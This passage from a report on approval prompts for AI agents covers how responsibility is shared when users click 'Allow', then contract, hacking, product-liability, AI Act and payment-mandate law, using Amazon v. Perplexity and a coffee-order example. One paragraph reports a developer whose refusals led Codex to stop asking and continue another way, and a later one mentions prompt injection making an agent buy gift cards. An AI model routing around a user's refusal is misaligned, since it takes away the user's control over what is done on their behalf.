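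The browser research is the most encouraging of the three because it suggests that people don't ignore every warning. But an agent's request is harder to judge than a permission screen at installation, since the agent chooses its next command during the task. Salerno and colleagues also mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result. Checking intermediate steps can keep an early mistake from affecting later ones.

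### Responsibility when the prompt hides the consequence

When an approved action causes harm, a host can point out that the user clicked "Allow". How much this excuses the host should depend on what the user could have learned from the prompt.

A person who approves "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" knows what will happen and what it costs. If they regret it later, most of the responsibility is theirs, even though the agent shouldn't have proposed it. When a user approves sending report.csv to an approved auditor, they agree only to what the prompt describes. In this case, the agent's earlier work had left raw invoice rows in the file, which the user had explicitly said not to send. Blaming the user would mean expecting them to open every attachment and check it against everything the agent had done, which is most of the work they had delegated.

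The host is usually best placed to prevent this, because it has the user's instruction and the record of earlier steps. Unsafe approvals fell sharply when people received this information, which suggests that it matters. The tool developer and the service may have to supply other details, such as a file's owner, but the host has to include them when it asks the user for approval.

If the host can't determine an action's consequence, for example because a tool returns too little information, it should show the user what is missing. Hossain and colleagues' system keeps "unknown" separate from "allowed" and "violation" for this reason. An "Allow this action?" prompt that doesn't mention the gap leaves the user to assume that the host has checked.

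Too many prompts can also make a consequence hard to notice, even if every prompt is accurate. Anthropic's testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command by the 51st prompt, though it may have been as clear as the first. The host can count the prompts it has shown, and it can group routine actions or ask about a whole plan. Users share some responsibility when they ignore a clear and infrequent warning. A company also has a weak case if it sets a three-hour deadline and then blames its developer for not reading 200 prompts.

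Automatic review places more of the responsibility on the host. If Anthropic's classifier allows a deletion, the user hasn't approved it, though they may have chosen auto mode and accepted some risk. A user who received auto mode as the default has made a much weaker choice than one who switched it on after reading about the classifier's misses. The host should make it obvious when a model is deciding, and record the model's approvals separately from the user's. Of the practitioners surveyed, 57.9% wanted lasting logs of what the agent had done.

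Refusals can also be unclear. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in some other way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Looking for another route is often useful, and Claude Code tells its agent to do so after a block. But "don't read my password file" may mean that the agent should avoid only that file, or that it should not attempt anything that needs the password. The host could offer both options in the prompt and enforce the user's choice for the rest of the task.

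## User approval in law and in payments

Clicking "Approve" may legally bind a user to a deal with a shop. It may also reduce what the companies behind the agent owe if the deal was a mistake, but this effect is much less reliable.

Legislators wrote many of the relevant rules before anyone used agents, and the sources carry very different weight:

| Source | Kind | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Model statute for US states | Law in every state except New York |
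| UNCITRAL model law on automated contracting (2024) | Model statute for countries | None until a country enacts it |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Appeals court ruling, August 2026 | Precedent in the western US on one narrow point |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Enacted | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enacted | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's AB 316 | Enacted | Since 1 January 2026 |
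| Agent Payments Protocol | Industry specification | Only what companies agree to by contract |

Law firms have also published readings of these sources, which are opinion and bind nobody.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In most of the United States, a contract can be binding without an approval step. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) covers contracts made by "electronic agents", programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The Massachusetts General Court's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, is typical. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for instance when the person freely does something they have reason to know will complete the purchase. Ohio's version, *Automated transaction contracts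 terms*, includes the act's third rule, that ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms.

So a user whose assistant buys coffee can't escape the contract merely by proving that she never saw the checkout page. But section 14 removes only that objection, and the shop must still show that the assistant's act was legally hers. In their official comments, which guide courts but aren't law, the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. Writing in 1999, they also anticipated artificial intelligence that would learn from experience, and left the courts to decide how the law should treat it.

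The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but requires the electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". In *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the law firm Proskauer considers the statutes on electronic transactions well established, but still treats whether an AI tool's purchases are enforceable as a basic question to work through.

### Ten boxes or a hundred

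Suppose a user in Ohio wants ten boxes of coffee at $12 each, but the shop receives an order for 100. She expected to pay $120 but owes $1,200.

The easiest version has no assistant in it. She types "100" by mistake into the shop's automated checkout, which takes the order at once. Section 10 of the uniform act, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* reproduces under that title, lets an individual undo an error she made in dealing with another party's electronic agent. The condition, in the wording of the *New Jersey Statutes*, is that the electronic agent gave no "opportunity for the prevention or correction" of the error. She must also do three things when she discovers the mistake:

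- promptly tell the shop about it and that she didn't mean to be bound
- take reasonable steps to return the goods, following the shop's reasonable instructions
- not use the goods or benefit from them

She could therefore lose the right by opening a box to make coffee. The shop can't remove the right in its terms of service, because section 10 doesn't allow the parties to vary it by agreement.

If the checkout had displayed "100 boxes, $1,200" and waited for a second click, she would have had a chance to correct the number. The official comments give a confirmation screen as an example of such an opportunity. The act doesn't require shops to add one, but a shop without one risks having to take the goods back.

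Suppose she types "ten boxes" and her assistant orders 100. Section 10 covers "an error made by the individual", and the comments describe it as a rule about human error. On a literal reading it doesn't help her, because the assistant made the error. She could argue that the assistant is her tool and that its error counts as hers, like a typing error on a faulty keyboard. The shop would answer that the provision protects people who mistype and doesn't extend to people who delegate. Both readings are defensible under the current wording.

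The screen complicates things further, because it matters who displayed it and who looked at it:

| Who got the number wrong | Confirmation screen | Likely position under section 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | None | She can undo the order if she acts promptly and returns the coffee unused |
| The user | The shop shows it and she clicks | She can't use section 10 |
| The assistant | None | Unclear, because the mistake may not count as hers |
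| The assistant | The shop shows it and the assistant clicks | Probably no right, since the shop offered the chance |
| The assistant | The host shows it and she approves without noticing | Arguable either way |

In the fourth row, the user never sees the shop's question because the assistant answers it for her. OpenAI's guidance allows this if she has given permission beforehand.

In the last row, the user made an error herself by overlooking the "100", and her chance to correct it came from the host, not the shop's software. Oddly, a strict reading of section 10 might help her more after a careless approval than after no approval at all. A court would more likely decide that she had the chance to correct her error, whichever company provided it.

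Where section 10 doesn't apply, US courts apply the ordinary law of mistake. They usually let one side out of a contract because of its own serious mistake only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Enforcing a $1,200 bill for coffee probably isn't unconscionable. But a shop that has sent the same household ten boxes every month has some reason to suspect that an order for 100 is a mistake.

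Section 10 concerns only the buyer and the shop, so it doesn't settle whether the company behind the assistant must repay the buyer. To recover money from that company, she would need a claim under its terms of service, consumer law or negligence, and US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss.

European consumers have stronger protection. Under Article 8 of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the button must be clearly labelled. If the shop doesn't comply, the order doesn't bind the consumer. The law therefore makes the service responsible for providing an approval step. The legislators assumed that the consumer would press the button, so it is unclear what an agent's click acknowledges. For most goods, the consumer can also withdraw within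 14 days without giving a reason, which would usually settle the coffee case with much less argument.

### What the UNCITRAL model law would change

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, adopted its model law on automated contracting in July 2024, with AI systems in mind. As under the US act, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed the system's individual actions. The model law has more detailed rules on whose actions they are. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who used the system to take them, even if the result was unexpected.

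As an exception, the other party can't rely on an action that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that. In the coffee case, the order for 100 boxes would at first count as the user's own. She could then argue that nobody who asks for ten expects 100, and that the shop should have realized this from her earlier orders. If the buyer were an office of 300 people placing its first order, the shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake and could hold the office to the contract.

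Section 10 of the US act depends mainly on whether the shop's software offered a chance to correct the mistake. The UNCITRAL exception depends on what each side could expect, and it can protect a company as well as an individual. It also fits an agent's own mistake better, because it doesn't require the user to have made the error. Under that exception, a confirmation screen would matter only as evidence. If the user had approved "100 boxes, $1,200", she could hardly claim that the order surprised her, but the lack of a screen wouldn't by itself release her from the order.

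### When the website refuses the agent

An approval can also fail because the service doesn't want to deal with the agent. The leading case, Amazon v. Perplexity, concerns Perplexity's Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them (Amazon, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

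Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the district court initially sided with Amazon, granting a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban while the case continues) on 9 March 2026. The court considered it likely that Perplexity lacked authorization because Amazon hadn't given any, even if customers had let the assistant into their accounts. The ban never took effect because the appeals court suspended it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

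On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The user tells the assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

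The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the decisive fact was that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The user had accessed Amazon with Perplexity's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

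The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon at all, so it didn't decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the same court had held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop, even though Facebook users had agreed to its service. That precedent still stands for companies whose own systems contact the website. An agent whose browser runs on the platform's servers, as in ChatGPT's agent mode, looks closer to Power Ventures than to Comet. The same click could therefore have different legal effects depending on where the browser runs, which few users would know.

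The opinion is also narrow. The panel stated that it did not address whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

That footnote could hurt the users on whom Perplexity's winning argument relied. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves them. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be breaking Amazon's rules. Goldman sees a case for giving legal weight to a website's clear refusal, but also a danger that people will take on serious legal risk without realizing it. This is his opinion, but it follows quite directly from the court's reasoning.

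Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and began to rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

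In the latest ruling, on 1 December 2026, the district judge removed parts of the amended complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the mobile version contacts Amazon from Perplexity's own servers, the August reasoning would no longer protect it. At a hearing in November, the judge had also suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The rulings so far concern a temporary ban and which claims can proceed, and no court has finally decided who is right.

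But a service can block an agent without waiting for a court. In September, Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to take Amazon out of the product. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

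A user's approval of a purchase covers only what the host may do on their behalf. The shop can still refuse the agent, and it may enforce the terms of the user's account. A host that knows a shop forbids agents should say so in the approval prompt, because most users won't have read the shop's conditions of use and their accounts are at risk.

### Software makers under the EU's liability rules

When an agent causes damage, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. They have to show a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must pass laws to implement it.

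Software now clearly counts as a product, whether the user installs it or uses it over the internet. An AI provider is a manufacturer in the same sense as a company that makes physical goods. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. For an agent, the host is the most likely manufacturer, and the model or a plugin could be a component. A plugin that the host reviewed and published in its own directory fits this rule better than a server the user downloaded from a stranger. This is an interpretation, as courts have not yet applied the directive to agents.

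If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. This helps the user, who doesn't have to find out whether the model misread her request or the plugin deleted the wrong folder. A small software company and the manufacturer can agree in advance that the software company won't have to reimburse the manufacturer.

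The directive covers fewer losses than a user might expect:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An agent controlling a heating system causes a fire that damages a home | Yes, if the product was defective |
| An agent permanently deletes a family's photos | Yes, on the same condition |
| The family can restore the photos free from a backup | Probably no compensable loss |
| An agent deletes data used for professional purposes | No |
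| An agent orders 90 boxes of coffee too many | No, because this is purely financial loss |

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company in PocketOS's position couldn't have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database. Any recovery would depend on the company's contracts with its suppliers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its foreseeable use. A court could well find that an assistant is defective if it permanently deletes personal photos without asking for approval.

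If the host did ask and the user clicked "Allow", it can argue that her own fault should reduce or cancel the compensation. The directive permits this, but according to its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. The host's argument is strongest if the prompt clearly said "Permanently delete 4,000 photos" and weak if it displayed only an identifier. The studies in which people approved many unsafe requests would also help the user, because they show that careless approval is a foreseeable use of the product. The directive also bars the host from using its terms of service to limit this liability towards the injured person.

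### Human oversight under the AI Act

Of the enacted rules, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act come closest to a general duty of human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used to filter job applications or assess a person's creditworthiness. An assistant that orders coffee or tidies an inbox normally isn't classed as high-risk.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants and send rejections. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The provider can build oversight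 measures into the system or specify measures for the employer to carry out.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do the work. The employer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under the employer's control for at least six months. A person who uses an agent for private purposes isn't a deployer and has none of these duties.

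Neither article requires an approval click before every rejection letter. The employer might comply by reviewing the ranking daily, provided someone can correct it before letters go out. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections an hour to meet a manager's deadline has no real chance to interpret each result, so the employer may have 200 recorded approvals without effective oversight.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery. A breach can lead to fines but doesn't directly entitle a rejected applicant to compensation. However, under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of a mandatory safety rule can help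 a claimant prove a defect.

### California's rule on the autonomy defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a company's argument that its agent took the harmful action without anyone at the company choosing it.

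The word "used" means that the user is covered as well as the companies. If someone's agent emails a customer list to a stranger and the customers sue, neither the model's developer nor the person who ran the agent can argue in their defense that the software acted on its own.

However, AB 316 creates no new liability. The customers must still prove their case, and defendants can still raise other arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The host can still produce a record that the user approved the email, and the user can reply that the prompt showed the file's name but not its contents. Under the statute, defendants can't blame the agent, and the court decides how to divide responsibility among the people and companies. Similarly, an application developer can't defend itself just by calling the model unpredictable, but it can show that a supplier's faulty component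 caused the loss.

### Signed mandates for payments

Payments depend on proof of what the user agreed to. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies. Its main idea is the mandate, a digital record signed with a cryptographic key. If anyone changes the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

In the first published version, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

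1. The user asks an agent for ten boxes of coffee.
2. The shop puts together a cart with the items, price and payment terms, and signs it. The shop thereby commits itself to that offer for a short time.
3. The user's device shows her the final cart on a screen the agent doesn't control.
4. She approves it, and a key on her device signs the approval. The signed data includes a hash of the cart, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
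5. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

This ties the approval to the exact purchase. The agent frameworks leave that step to each application developer. If the agent changes the order from ten boxes to 100 after she signs, the hash won't match, and the shop or the payment company can reject the order.

If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, she can't review the final cart, so she signs an intent mandate in advance. The mandate describes the purchase in ordinary language and can limit the shops, the products and the time, or require that the goods be returnable. The agent buys later, when it finds something that fits. The published software requires her final confirmation by default, unless she has signed a mandate that waives it. A shop that isn't sure what she wanted can also ask her to come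 back and confirm.

An intent mandate is a signed standing rule, and its wording determines how tightly it limits the agent. "Ten boxes of this coffee, at most $150, by Friday" leaves little room for error, but "Keep the office in coffee" might cover an order of 100 boxes. If the user disputed that order, the signature would mainly help the shop.

A valid cart mandate is strong evidence that this cart was signed with the key on the user's device and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the user read the quantity or, if someone else could unlock the phone, that the user was the one holding it. An intent mandate proves what limits the user signed, but someone still has to judge whether the agent's purchase fell within a phrase like "good coffee".

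### Who bears the disputed charge

AP2 supplies evidence. It can't decide who pays, because that depends on the law, the card network's rules and the contracts between banks and shops. For the coffee order, the likely results are these:

| What the mandate shows | Who is in the weaker position |
|---|---|
| The user signed a cart for 100 boxes | The user |
| The user signed a cart for ten, and the shop charged for 100 | The shop |
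| The user was absent and had set a limit of ten boxes and $150 | The shop, or the payment company that let the charge through |
| The user was absent and had signed "keep the office in coffee" | The user, unless the quantity was plainly absurd |

The table applies when each company can check the limits. If the shop never received the intent mandate, it might reasonably have accepted the order, and more of the blame would fall on the company running the agent. Whether the user could recover the money from that company would again depend on its terms and on consumer law.

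US payment law protects people well against thieves but much less against people they have authorized to pay for them. For credit cards, federal law caps the cardholder's liability at $50 when someone without authority uses the card and the cardholder gets no benefit. For debit cards, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. But under the official interpretation of the debit rules, a consumer who gives another person a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

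The interpretation was written with family members and co-workers in mind, so it may not cover an agent, which isn't a person. Even then, a court could treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under a different statute, and conclude that the user made the transfer herself. Either way, she probably has to pay if the agent buys too much. She has a much better claim if an attacker used a prompt injection to make the agent buy gift cards, because the attacker never had her authority.

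In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment promptly. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a record that someone used a card or app doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment. A signed cart is usually better evidence. When the customer approves an online payment, the bank's security check must normally be tied to the exact amount and recipient. The user-present mandate suits this requirement, but an intent mandate signed days earlier may not specify the amount or the recipient.

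An EU customer can claim a refund within eight weeks for some payments that the shop initiates, if the original authorization didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. A user who authorized "coffee for the month" and was charged €1,200 might qualify, if the payment was of this kind. If the shop believed she owed the money, it would then have to pursue her under the sales contract.
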